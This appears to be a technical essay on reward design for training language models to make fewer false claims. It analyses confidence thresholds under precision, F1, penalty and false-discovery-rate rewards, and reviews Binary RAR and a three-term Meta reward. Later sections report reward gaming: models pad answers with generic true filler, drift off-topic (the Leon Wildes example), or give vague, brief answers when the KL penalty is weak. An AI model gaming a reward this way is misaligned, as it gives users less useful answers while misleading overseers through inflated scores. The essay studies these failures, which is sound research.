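Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also tested a detail bonus of $\lambda\ln(1+S)$. For an answer with $S$ supported claims so far, the threshold becomes

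$$p>\frac{S/(n+1)}{1+\lambda\,(n+2)\ln\frac{S+2}{S+1}}$$

If a biography already has 27 true and 3 false claims, the model must be about 87% sure of another claim before stating it when the reward has no bonus. The threshold falls to 86% with a bonus weight of $\lambda=0.01$ and to 78% with $\lambda=0.1$, the two weights tried in the paper. The paper's main model uses no bonus.

### F1@K and half the current score

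F1@K has a much lower threshold. As long as $S$ is no greater than $K$, precision is $S/n$ and recall is $S/K$, and their harmonic mean simplifies to

$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{K+n}$$

Another claim adds $p$ to the expected value of $S$ and 1 to the denominator, so it helps if

$$p>\frac{\mathbb{E}[S]}{K+n}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[F_1@K]}{2}$$

A claim is worth adding if its probability of being true is greater than half the current score. The score is at most 1, so this threshold is at most 50%, and a claim that is more likely true than false is always worth adding.

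Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the corresponding result for classifiers, such as a program that assigns subject headings to medical articles. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, it maximises F1 by assigning each label whose probability is at least half of that maximum F1. In their version, the number of labels that apply takes the place of $K$. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) reaches the same result by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

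Lipton and colleagues point out that the decision about an item depends on the other items, and this carries over to claims. In their example, a label with a probability of 0.1 should be predicted if it is the most likely in its batch, but not if it is in a large batch where all the others have a probability of 0.5. The best F1 for that large batch is about 2/3, and the threshold is half of that, about 1/3.

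The other consequence is that a classifier that gives every item the same probability maximises F1 by accepting all of them, however low that probability is. Lipton and colleagues call this behaviour "far from desirable" in their case study of 26,853 medical subject headings, where the classifier often predicts rare headings that it has no information about. Similarly, if a language model has 40 candidate claims, each 5% likely to be true, stating all of them earns 0.05 on average under F1@40 and stating none earns 0. The best policy is therefore to state all 40, of which about 38 will be false.

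The leniency ends when $S$ reaches $K$, because recall cannot rise any further. The threshold then jumps to roughly the current precision. Under F1@20, an answer with 19 true and three false claims has a threshold of 45%. One more true claim raises the threshold for the next claim to 87%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on the choice of $K$. For the biography with 27 true and three false claims, it is 90% under F1@20 and 21% under F1@100.

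### A fixed charge per false claim

The simplest way to set a threshold directly is to pay 1 for each true claim and charge $L$ for each false one. A claim is then worth $p-L(1-p)$ on average, which is positive if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

The confidence a model needs before stating a claim doesn't depend on the answer's length or the quality of its other claims. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1, 80% with a penalty of 4, and 90% with a penalty of 9.

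*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives this result for single questions that a model can either answer or decline. In earlier statistical work, *Asymptotic Theory of Dependent Bayesian Multiple Testing Procedures Under Possible Model Misspecification* (2016) gives the same formula for accepting a discovery when each false one carries a penalty of $c$, and attributes the underlying loss function to work from 2004. *Reliably determining which genes have a high posterior probability of differential expression*, a study of gene activity, sets a penalty of $c$ for a false discovery and $c'$ for a missed one. The threshold is then $c/(c+c')$, so it depends only on the ratio of the two penalties. It is also the same whether a reward gives credit for true claims or penalizes leaving them out.

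*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and penalise each error by $t/(1-t)$, which is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for 90%. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of 67%. For long answers, Liu and Wang's *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) adds 1 for every correct claim and subtracts 0.6 for every claim, correct or not, which sets the confidence threshold at 60% for any length.

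### How sure claims can carry a guess

Under a limit on the FDR, unlike under a reward, the model can state as much as fits within the limit. *A Unified View of False Discovery Rate Control* (Wen, 2018) gives the best procedure when the probabilities are known. The expected false share of a list is the average probability that its items are false, so the procedure ranks the candidates from surest to least sure and accepts them in that order for as long as this average stays within the limit.

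Under a 10% limit on the error rate, a model that has stated ten claims, each 99% likely to be true, can add an eleventh that is certain to be false. The expected number of errors rises from 0.1 to 1.1, and $1.1/11$ is exactly 10%. In general, after $n$ claims at 99%, the next one may have a probability of error of up to $0.1+0.09n$, which is 55% after five claims and 100% after ten.

Statisticians call this "cheating with FDR", a term that *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (Barber and Samworth, 2025) quotes from Finner and Roters (2001). In Finner and Roters's example, an experimenter who wants to reject one hypothesis adds a second that is almost certain to be rejected. A false rejection of the first would then make up only half of the discoveries, so the experimenter can test it at twice the nominal level, or 10% when the FDR limit is 5%. The padded lists in the previous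 section work the same way, but they could mislead readers only if the researcher hid the padding. Here the whole list meets the limit, and even a reader who sees all of it has no warning about the guess.

A precision reward is built on the same quantity, but sure claims affect it in the opposite way. Ten claims that are each 99% likely to be true give an expected reward of 0.99, and adding an eleventh that is 90% likely to be false lowers it to 0.91. Sure claims shrink the penalty for a guess, but the guess can raise the reward only if something else, such as a bonus for detail, outweighs the penalty that remains.

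Barber and Samworth mention the local false discovery rate as a response to this problem. It is the probability that a particular discovery is false, whatever else is on the list. A fixed penalty of $L$ per false claim limits this probability, since the model states a claim only if its probability of error is below $1/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 4, a claim that is 90% likely to be false lowers the reward by 3.5 on average, whether it follows ten sure claims or none.

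### Forty candidate claims

Suppose a model is asked for a biography and has 40 candidate claims, ten each with probabilities of 0.99, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 of being true. If it stated them all, 29.9 would be true on average. The table shows what it should state under each rule.

| Rule | Claims stated | Expected true | Expected false | Expected false share | Chance of no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
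| All-or-nothing, at least one claim required | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 99% |
| All-or-nothing, paid 1 per claim | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1.0% | 90% |
| Charge of 4 per false claim | 20 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 5.5% | 32% |
| Limit of 10% on the expected false share | 24 | 21.7 | 2.3 | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| F1@40 | 40 | 29.9 | 10.1 | 25% | about 1 in a million |

If the reward is one point per claim, given only when every claim is true, the expected reward for stating the ten surest claims is $10\times0.99^{10}$, or 9.04. An eleventh claim would raise the expected reward only if its probability of being true were above 10/11, or 0.909. Adding a claim at 0.9 would lower the expected reward to 8.95. The difference is small, but it leads the model to omit ten claims that are each 90% likely to be true.

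The 10% limit allows the first 20 claims, which have a false share of $1.1/20$, and four of the claims at 0.7, which raise the share to $2.3/24$. A fifth would raise it to $2.6/25$, or 10.4%. The model therefore states four of these claims and leaves out six others that are just as likely to be true. A limit of 5% would allow 18 claims, and a limit of 20% would allow 34.

A penalty of 4 per false claim sets the threshold at 0.8, which falls between the probabilities of two groups of claims, so any penalty from 2.4 to 8.9 would produce the same answer. Under F1@40, the first 30 claims score 0.740. The last ten each have a 0.4 probability of being true, so on average they add four true claims and six false ones. They still raise the score to 0.748, because 0.4 is just above half the current score (0.37).

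Precision and its smoothed version produce ties. If each claim has a 0.99 probability of being correct, stating any number of them from one to ten gives the same expected precision. Under smoothed precision, ten claims have an expected score of $9.9/11$ and twenty have $18.9/21$. Both equal 0.9, so the reward doesn't favor either output.

Without its ten surest claims, the model would, under the charge of 4, still state all ten claims at 0.9 and nothing below. Under the 10% limit, it would also state those ten but could no longer add any at 0.7. Under payment per claim for a clean answer, it would state nine of the claims at 0.9 instead of none, and a tenth would break even. Sure claims therefore let the model state more doubtful claims under a limit on the false share and fewer under payment for a clean answer, but make no difference under a fixed charge.

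### The score of an empty answer

The share of true claims is undefined for an answer with no claims, because it would be zero divided by zero. The statistical convention counts such an answer as error-free. Benjamini and Hochberg did not exclude experiments with no discoveries because, if every null hypothesis is true, the false share among the remaining experiments is always 100%, and no procedure can limit it.

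If a model declines nine out of ten requests for biographies of people who never existed and invents a life for the tenth, its FDR is 10%, but the false share among the answers that make claims is 100%.

Some benchmarks use the opposite convention and give an empty answer zero precision. Amatya and colleagues did this when testing FAITH, a training method whose rewards favour very short answers. On a set of fact-seeking instructions, its precision was 0.101, but it rose to 0.781 when they excluded answers without claims, which implies that only about 13% of the answers contained a claim. If the empty answers had counted as error-free, as in the statistical convention, precision would have been about 0.97.

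In training, the reward for making no claims determines when a model should make any. Under precision or the all-or-nothing reward, a single claim with probability $p$ of being true has an expected reward of $p$, so the model should state it only if $p$ is greater than the reward for making no claims. If that reward is 1, the model should never make a claim. If it is 0, the model should make a claim whenever it has one with some chance of being true. A developer could also set it in between, such as at 0.8, and the model should then make a claim only if its surest one is more than 80% likely to be true.

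A model that makes no claims also scores 0 under smoothed precision, per-claim reward and F1@K, so a first claim that is 95% likely to be false has a higher expected reward than no claim. With a fixed penalty for false claims, making no claims still scores 0 but a false claim scores below 0, so the first claim has to meet the same confidence threshold as any other.

### Why trained models may miss these thresholds

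During training, $p$ is the probability that the verifier will support a claim. If a verifier never accepts false claims but rejects 10% of true ones, $p$ is only 0.9 even for a claim to which the model assigns a 100% chance of being true. Under a per-claim reward, an eleventh claim would then never be worth adding. VeriScore, for example, does reject true claims. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims, and where both agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

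The training algorithm can also hide the size of a penalty. He and colleagues trace this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose that the answers in a group have only two different rewards and that a share $\rho$ of them earn the higher one. The two advantages are then

$$A_{\text{high}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}},\qquad A_{\text{low}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

The advantages do not depend on the sizes of the rewards. If half the answers are correct and half are wrong, correct answers get an advantage of 1 and wrong answers get −1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9.

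If all the long answers in a group make $n$ claims, a fixed penalty of $L$ per false claim gives an answer with $S$ correct claims a reward of $(1+L)S-Ln$. Standardising the rewards within the group removes both $1+L$ and $Ln$, so the advantages are the same for every $L$, and the same as under precision. The penalty can affect training only through groups whose answers differ in their number of claims, where the model can learn whether an extra claim was worth the risk.

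Experiments by He and colleagues on short questions suggest that the penalty for wrong answers does affect how sure a model must be before it answers. They wrote a confidence target into each prompt and matched the penalty to it. With ordinary GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model declined about equally often whatever the target. After they stopped dividing by the standard deviation and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, it declined about 19% of questions at a target of 10% and 49% at a target of 90%. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 68% to 81%. At the 90% target, however, it still answered questions that it should have declined.

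## Rewarding only answers with no false claim

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, with an all-or-nothing reward they call Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR. The larger model went from 8.8 true and 21.2 false claims per biography before training to 8.6 true and 5.0 false after it. In theory, such a reward should make a model write almost nothing. The KL penalty helps to explain why the model still made almost as many true claims as before.

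### How Binary RAR scores an answer

The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to select prompts whose answers contain checkable facts. They then searched Google with the answer recorded in WildChat, saved up to ten web pages per prompt, and dropped prompts with fewer than three. They did this once, before training, so the training loop doesn't wait for live searches.

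During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. For each answer, a program splits the saved pages into passages of 512 tokens and ranks them with BM25, a search formula that favours passages sharing rare words with the query. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the whole answer and the eight top-ranked passages in a single pass. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't.

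Checking the whole answer in one pass makes training two to four times faster than with a VeriScore reward, but it leaves less evidence for each claim. The eight passages total about 4,100 tokens for the whole answer, while the VeriScore reward that Chen and colleagues built for comparison retrieves about 1,000 tokens per claim. In an answer with 30 claims, a false one can easily go undetected because none of the eight passages mentions its subject. The saved pages may also contain nothing about a topic that the WildChat answer didn't raise.

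A claim that goes undetected in this way does not reduce the model's reward. The verifier's instructions count wrong dates, numbers, names, places and causes as errors, but not omissions. The paper is not quite consistent about unsupported claims. It first defines a correct answer as one whose information is all supported by evidence, but the formula and the instructions test only for contradictions. An invented life story would therefore earn the full reward if the passages contained nothing about the person.

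This leniency makes the reward attainable. VeriScore's annotators found that the evidence contradicted 2.8% of claims and failed to support 45%. At those rates, if claims are independent, 43% of 30-claim answers would have no contradicted claims, but only about one in 60 million would have support for every claim. The contradiction test also works better when searches fail. If all the saved pages are irrelevant, all eight answers earn 1, their advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A reward that required support would instead penalise true claims because the search failed.

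### The policy that training aims for

Dymetman points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that, without a KL penalty, a model that always repeats one answer with no false claim earns the same expected reward as a model that keeps the full variety of such answers. The penalty breaks this tie in favour of the model that stays closest to its starting behaviour.

If the model could give any probability to any answer, the policy with the best balance of reward and KL penalty for prompt $x$ would be

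$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With an all-or-nothing reward, the exponential is $e^{1/\beta}$ for a clean answer and 1 for any other. If the starting model gives a clean answer with probability $c$, the new probability $c_\beta$ satisfies

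$$\frac{c_\beta}{1-c_\beta}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a clean answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. It multiplies the probability of every clean answer by the same factor, so if a detailed clean answer was twice as likely as a sparse one, it stays twice as likely. In the abstract of the version they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Chen and colleagues report the theoretical result that the method makes answers with errors less likely and preserves the distribution of error-free ones.

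The ideal policy also preserves the relative probabilities of answers that contain errors, so it does not shift probability from a biography with 20 false claims to a biography with one.

A given $\beta$ can lead to very different shares of clean answers, depending on how often the starting model already gives them. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the starting model gives a clean answer 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it does so 50% of the time. He suggests choosing the target share first and calculating $\beta$ from it. For factuality, that share is one minus the familywise error rate, so $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty, could in principle set the error rate that an all-or-nothing reward otherwise leaves unspecified. In practice, one $\beta$ applies to all prompts, but the starting share varies by prompt and the developer would have to estimate it.

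As $\beta$ shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the starting model conditioned on being clean. One could imitate this conditioned model by sampling answers from the starting model and keeping the first clean one. Dymetman proves that the conditioned model has the smallest divergence from the starting model, $-\ln c$, of all policies that give only clean answers.

GRPO, which Chen and colleagues used, doesn't maximise exactly this objective, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Mroueh (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and a KL penalty, the probability of success under GRPO converges to a fixed level that is always higher than the starting model's. The direction of change that the theory predicts is therefore still correct.

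However, GRPO may not treat all clean answers alike. The formula in Chen and colleagues' paper divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. Two clean answers in a group have the same advantage, but each token of a 200-token answer is weighted five times as heavily as each token of a 1,000-token answer. This favours short clean answers, whereas the ideal policy would not.

### Why clean answers are shorter

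Even the conditioned model writes shorter answers than the starting model, because the starting model's long answers are less often clean. A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose the number of claims $N$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $m$, the standard distribution for counts of independent events, and each claim is true with probability $q$, independently of the others. Then

$$\Pr(N=n\mid\text{clean})\;\propto\;\frac{m^n}{n!}\,q^n=\frac{(mq)^n}{n!}$$

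This is a Poisson distribution with mean $mq$. If the starting model averages 30 claims per answer and each is 90% likely to be true, its clean answers average 27 claims. Its answers as a whole also average 27 true claims, because the numbers of true and false claims in an answer are independent under these assumptions. Conditioning therefore removes the false claims without reducing the average number of true ones.

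The biographies by Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two models, are close to this pattern in one respect. With $m=30.0$ and $q=8.8/30.0$, the calculation predicts the second row of this table.

| Claims per biography | All | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 8.8 | 21.2 |
| Conditioned on being clean (calculated) | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 |
| After training | 13.6 | 8.6 | 5.0 |

The number of true claims hardly changed, as predicted, but about a quarter of the false claims remained.

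Chen and colleagues conclude that the model filters out uncertain statements and keeps confident ones. The averages support this, because cutting the biographies from 30.0 to 13.6 claims without regard to truth would have left only 4.0 true claims, and the trained model's biographies contain 8.6. But the averages don't show that these are the same true claims as before. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model avoided errors about Connecticut and Rhode Island and added other states named after royalty. In a biography, a model could likewise replace a specific date with a safer, more general statement without changing the count.

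Conditioning preserves the average number of true claims only if the number of claims per answer follows a Poisson distribution. If the starting model always made 30 claims, its clean answers would also have 30, all true. If the number of claims varies more than in a Poisson distribution, conditioning lowers the average number of true claims. Suppose half of a model's answers have 10 claims and half have 30, and each claim is 90% likely to be true. The short answers are clean 35% of the time and the long ones 4%. The model's answers contain 18 true claims on average, but its clean answers average only 12.

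Refusals are an extreme case. Under the Poisson assumptions, the chance that one of Qwen3-8B's original biographies is clean is $e^{-21.2}$, or about one in 1.6 billion. A refusal also counts as clean. If the model refused to write a biography once in a million attempts, a refusal would be about 1,600 times as likely as a clean biography. The conditioned model would then refuse more than 99.9% of the time, even though conditioning doesn't change the relative probabilities of clean answers.

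The effect is much milder when the model knows the subject well. Conditioning happens separately for each prompt, so with 30 claims that are each 95% likely to be true, clean answers would average 28.5 claims. If each claim were only 10% likely to be true, they would average three. A developer would want answers about a famous person to be longer than answers about an obscure one, and a general instruction to write less would not produce that difference.

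### Before and after training

Chen and colleagues tested long answers on biographies and on WildHallucinations, a set of questions about real people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. The table gives the percentage of claims the test counted as false, before and after training.

| Model | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2 → 45.8 | 47.6 → 29.2 | 61.9 → 37.5 |
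| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 → 46.5 | 50.5 → 28.9 | 66.2 → 37.7 |

The smaller model started out worse and ended up almost level with the larger one. On short questions, Qwen3-8B's share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, partly because it declined to answer more of them. The headline reduction for long answers is still 39.3% in the ICML version. For short questions, the ICML abstract gives a 54.4% reduction in wrong answers, while the 2025 abstract gave reductions of 44.4% and 21.7% on two benchmarks. These figures appear to come from the same results, with the older ones showing the percentage-point drop on each benchmark and the newer one showing the relative drop in the average across both.

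These gains may not come from strictness, since a fractional reward based on VeriScore brought Qwen3-8B's long-form average down to 40.6%. The gains may also be hard to reproduce. When *Only Say What You Know* trained Qwen3-8B with Binary RAR, the model's average F1@K rose only from 65.63 to 65.76.

General ability changed little during training. Across ten benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, the average went from 61.6 to 62.2 for the larger model and from 58.7 to 58.2 for the smaller one. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of answers to open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B won 54.7% of comparisons before training and 53.9% after, although its answers had become shorter. The stopping rule contributed to this stability, because Chen and colleagues ended training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any benchmark of general ability.

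Even after training, the reported share of claims counted as false in Qwen3-8B's biographies was 45.8%, but the claim counts (5.0 false out of 13.6) give 36.8%. The reported percentage is probably an average over biographies, which gives a biography with few claims as much weight as one with many. That average would be higher if the shorter biographies had a larger share of errors, perhaps because their subjects were obscure.

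If 45.8% is such an average, it is an estimate of the false discovery rate. The familywise error rate cannot be lower, so at least 45.8% of the scored biographies contain a claim that the test counts as false. The share is probably far higher. If the number of false claims per biography followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5.0, more than 99% of biographies would contain at least one. By this test, the model therefore hardly ever writes a biography without a false claim, even though it was trained with a reward for answers that contain none.

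The test applies a stricter standard than the one used in training. GPT-4.1 extracts the claims, GPT-4.1-mini judges whether ten short passages about the subject support each one, and every unsupported claim counts as false. Some of the remaining 5.0 claims may therefore be true, or at least of a kind the reward never penalised.

The large drop on the test is more surprising, given that the reward ignores unsupported claims. Dependence between claims may explain it. A model that invents someone's life will usually contradict the web pages at some point, and the reward of 0 then makes the whole answer less likely, including the inventions the verifier could not check.

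The KL penalty doesn't explain why so many errors remain. Under the Poisson assumptions, most of the ideal policy's biographies would be clean at any $\beta$ below about 0.047. At 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, about 98% would be clean. Chen and colleagues used 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, which multiplies the odds of a clean answer by $e^{1000}$. With a penalty that weak, the ideal policy would almost never make an error that the verifier can detect.

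The trained model falls short of the ideal policy for other reasons. Training lasted about 2,000 steps with 16 prompts per step, far too few to reach such extreme odds. The ideal policy also depends on how the verifier judges each possible answer, whereas the trained model has to write about new people without seeing any evidence. It can avoid a false claim only if it has some internal sign that the claim is doubtful. Without that sign, no choice of $\beta$ would help it tell true claims from false ones, and it could make fewer false claims only by saying less.

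### What happens when the KL penalty is weak

Chen and colleagues also trained a model with different values of $\beta$. At 0.001, the model earned its reward by giving brief, uninformative answers, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell. At 0.003, its answers stayed informative and still had fewer errors. The safe value seems to depend on the model, because Qwen3-8B kept its win rate with a $\beta$ of 0.001 in the main experiment.

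This finding conflicts with the lay summary of the ICML version, where Chen and colleagues write that "Models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers". The reward does not discourage such answers, so only the KL penalty and the stopping rule preserve detail.

The difference between the two settings must come from how training approaches the ideal policy. With $\beta$ at 0.003, that policy already multiplies the odds of an answer with no false claim by $e^{333}$, which is effectively infinite for any realistic prompt, so lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 should change it very little.

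Dymetman's paper offers a possible mechanism. It starts from the common finding that models trained on mathematics with rewards of 0 or 1 become more accurate on a single attempt but solve fewer problems across many attempts, sometimes fewer than the starting model. The conditioned model would not lose variety in this way, but a neural network may be unable to represent it. To represent it, the network would have to adjust its probabilities at every point where answers branch so that all clean answers keep their relative probabilities, which is much harder than memorizing one clean answer.

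When the conditioned model is out of reach, the objective has to trade clean answers against closeness to the starting model. It prefers policy $\pi'$ to policy $\pi$ if

$$\mu'-\mu>\beta\,(D'-D)$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the shares of clean answers under the two policies, and $D$ and $D'$ are their divergences from the starting model. With $\beta$ at 0.001, one extra percentage point of clean answers justifies up to 10 more units of divergence. With $\beta$ at 0.003, it justifies only 3.3. Ten units is a great deal, since it means that the policy's answers are typically about 22,000 times as likely as they were under the starting model.

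Dymetman compares two policies in an example with five possible outputs. The first is valid 93% of the time and very close to the conditioned model. The second is valid 98% of the time but gives one output 88% of the probability. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06, the second policy scores better on the objective, even though it has lost most of the variety.

Dymetman also trained a tiny model to write sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which were valid if the first digit equalled the last. The starting model wrote valid sequences 35% of the time. The model being trained was limited to choosing the third digit based only on the second. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it could write by copying the previous digit. The conditioned model would have given about half of its probability to the other six valid sequences, which the trained model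 rarely wrote. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the trained model wrote 000 97% of the time.

Language models don't have this handicap, since they can look back at everything they have written. But Dymetman saw a collapse at small values of $\beta$ even with a model that didn't have the handicap and could have represented the conditioned model exactly. Early in training, the quickest way to produce more valid outputs was to move towards a single sequence, and the model never recovered. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that developers should lower $\beta$ in stages.

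Dymetman describes the collapse as a qualitative prediction. The brief answers at 0.001 are consistent with it but don't prove it, because the conditioned model can also favour short answers and refusals, as the Poisson calculation shows. For factual questions, repetition would not be a great loss if the repeated answer were detailed, but the safest answers may also be the least informative.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher, Dymetman and colleagues (2025) train the model directly towards the conditioned model. They replace the usual divergence with a family of alternatives, some of which penalise the model for neglecting any of the correct answers. On a benchmark of formal proofs, their method beat all earlier ones at coverage, which falls when a model loses variety. Long factual answers would be harder, because the version that best protects variety needs samples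 from the conditioned model or a good approximation to it. At the rate calculated for Qwen3-8B's biographies, finding one sample with no false claim would take about 1.6 billion attempts.

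## Rewarding the share of claims that are true

Unlike an all-or-nothing reward, a fractional reward scores a biography with five false claims higher than one with 20. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta used a fractional reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and its precision across six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. But true claims that don't help answer the question can also raise a fractional reward, and some versions of the trained model made many of them.

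Chen and colleagues noted that two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, had lower precision than their counterparts without such reasoning. On the same benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B had 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Chen and colleagues suspected that developers had neglected factuality when training reasoning models on mathematics and code, so they set out to train a model to reason about facts.

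### A reward with three terms

An answer $y$ with $S$ supported claims and $V$ others earns

$$r=\frac{S}{S+V+1}+\lambda\ln(1+S)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[y\succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

if it keeps its reasoning and its final answer in separate marked sections, and −1 if it doesn't.

The first term, smoothed precision, discourages false claims. The second rewards detail, so a few safe facts are not enough for a high reward. The logarithm makes each additional claim add less to the reward than the one before.

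A model could still earn both terms by answering some other question. Chen and colleagues imagine one that recites the same Wikipedia article whatever the user asks. The third term is meant to prevent this by adding $\mu$ to the reward if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, $y_{\text{ref}}$, from the model as it was before training. That earlier model is also the judge. It writes its own answer to the question, then compares the answer being scored with $y_{\text{ref}}$.

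With $\mu$ at 0.1, winning the comparison is worth as much as ten percentage points of precision. Going from 20 to 40 supported claims is worth 6.7 points if $\lambda$ is 0.1 and 0.7 points if it is 0.01. A model therefore still gets a higher reward by leaving the subject if it gains more than ten points that way. Suppose it has learned little about a person and can write either a biography with a smoothed precision of 0.3 or an essay on the person's profession with a smoothed precision of 0.9. Without a detail bonus, the essay gets a reward of 0.9 even if it loses the comparison, while the biography gets 0.4 if it wins.

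### Results on six benchmarks

Llama 4 generated the 7,000 training questions, such as why some materials conduct electricity better than others. The untrained model generated ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, and Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. They used the other 4,000 questions for GRPO with the new reward.

They also compared GRPO with DPO, which learns from stored pairs of a better and a worse answer. In each pair, the better answer's precision had to be more than ten points higher, and the two lengths could differ by at most about 10%. Without the length limit, the better answers would mostly have been the shorter ones, and the model would have learned to be brief.

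| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuned | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer. DPO made the model almost as precise as GRPO did, but GPT-4o usually preferred the untrained model's answers to the DPO model's. The paper reports that GRPO increased supported claims by 23%, but the true figure may be nearer 20%, because the untrained model's results on the six benchmarks average 24.1, not 23.5.

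The extra detail came mostly from some of the benchmarks. On LongFact, whose questions call for several paragraphs, precision rose by 19 points but the number of supported claims hardly changed, from 36.8 to 37.2. On Factory-Hard, a set of questions on which the untrained model's precision was only 22.2%, supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2, which accounts for about two fifths of the total gain in detail. The model had no search tool, so it must either have already known these additional facts or have switched to easier ones. Its win rate on Factory-Hard was 47.1%, the lowest of the six benchmarks, which suggests that at least some of the additions were easier facts.

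One of the paper's examples shows both kinds of change. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model wrongly wrote that the logician Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist and that the emergency department had over 170,000 visits a year. The trained model left out both errors, called the department one of the busiest in the city, and added the hospital's street address. It also added that Bellevue, like many healthcare facilities, played a critical role in the COVID-19 pandemic, a safe claim about almost any large hospital.

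### What each term contributed

Chen and colleagues repeated the GRPO stage with different terms switched on.

| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
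| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second row is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which reports that a model trained only for factuality learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. When precision was the only reward term, the model made 30.0 supported claims per answer, more than the untrained model and far more than the 17.5 it made when GRPO began.

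The likely explanation is the extra 1 in the denominator, which favours longer answers. An answer with a single, certain claim scores 1 under plain precision and 0.5 under smoothed precision, while an answer with 21 true claims out of 30 scores 0.7 and 0.68. Answers did become less detailed in the fine-tuning stage, where Chen and colleagues picked the most precise of ten. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites their paper for the view that precision-only rewards favour short answers. That is plausible for plain precision, but the ablation doesn't show it for the smoothed version.

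The precision-only model's weakness was relevance. Its win rate was 43.5%, and this fell to 36.9% with the detail bonus, even though both precision and detail improved. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model had added correct but general statements that had little to do with the question.

The claim counts also suggest that the detail bonus added generalities rather than specific facts. With the bonus, the model made 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones, so about 95% of the net addition was supported, compared with 75% of the precision-only model's claims. A model is unlikely to be that accurate about specific facts it had previously left out, but it could easily be that accurate about generalities. When the relevance term was on, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 added 15.2 supported and 6.2 unsupported claims. About 71% of these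 were supported, close to the 73% for the model without the bonus, so they were probably claims of ordinary difficulty, though GPT-4o still judged the longer answers to be worse.

The detail bonus may not fully explain the drop to 36.9%. At a $\lambda$ of 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the accompanying rise in precision adds almost 0.05. The precision-only reward therefore gave nearly the same incentive to write generalities. Chen and colleagues report a single result for each setting, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs.

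### Filler claims and the false discovery rate

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes is. Wildes was the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation from the United States in the 1970s. The model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then offered information about immigration law instead and gave a long list of correct facts. The answer scored well on both precision and detail.

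These facts are filler claims. They raise precision without removing any errors. Adding near-certain hypotheses to a list of tests can lower the false discovery rate in the same way.

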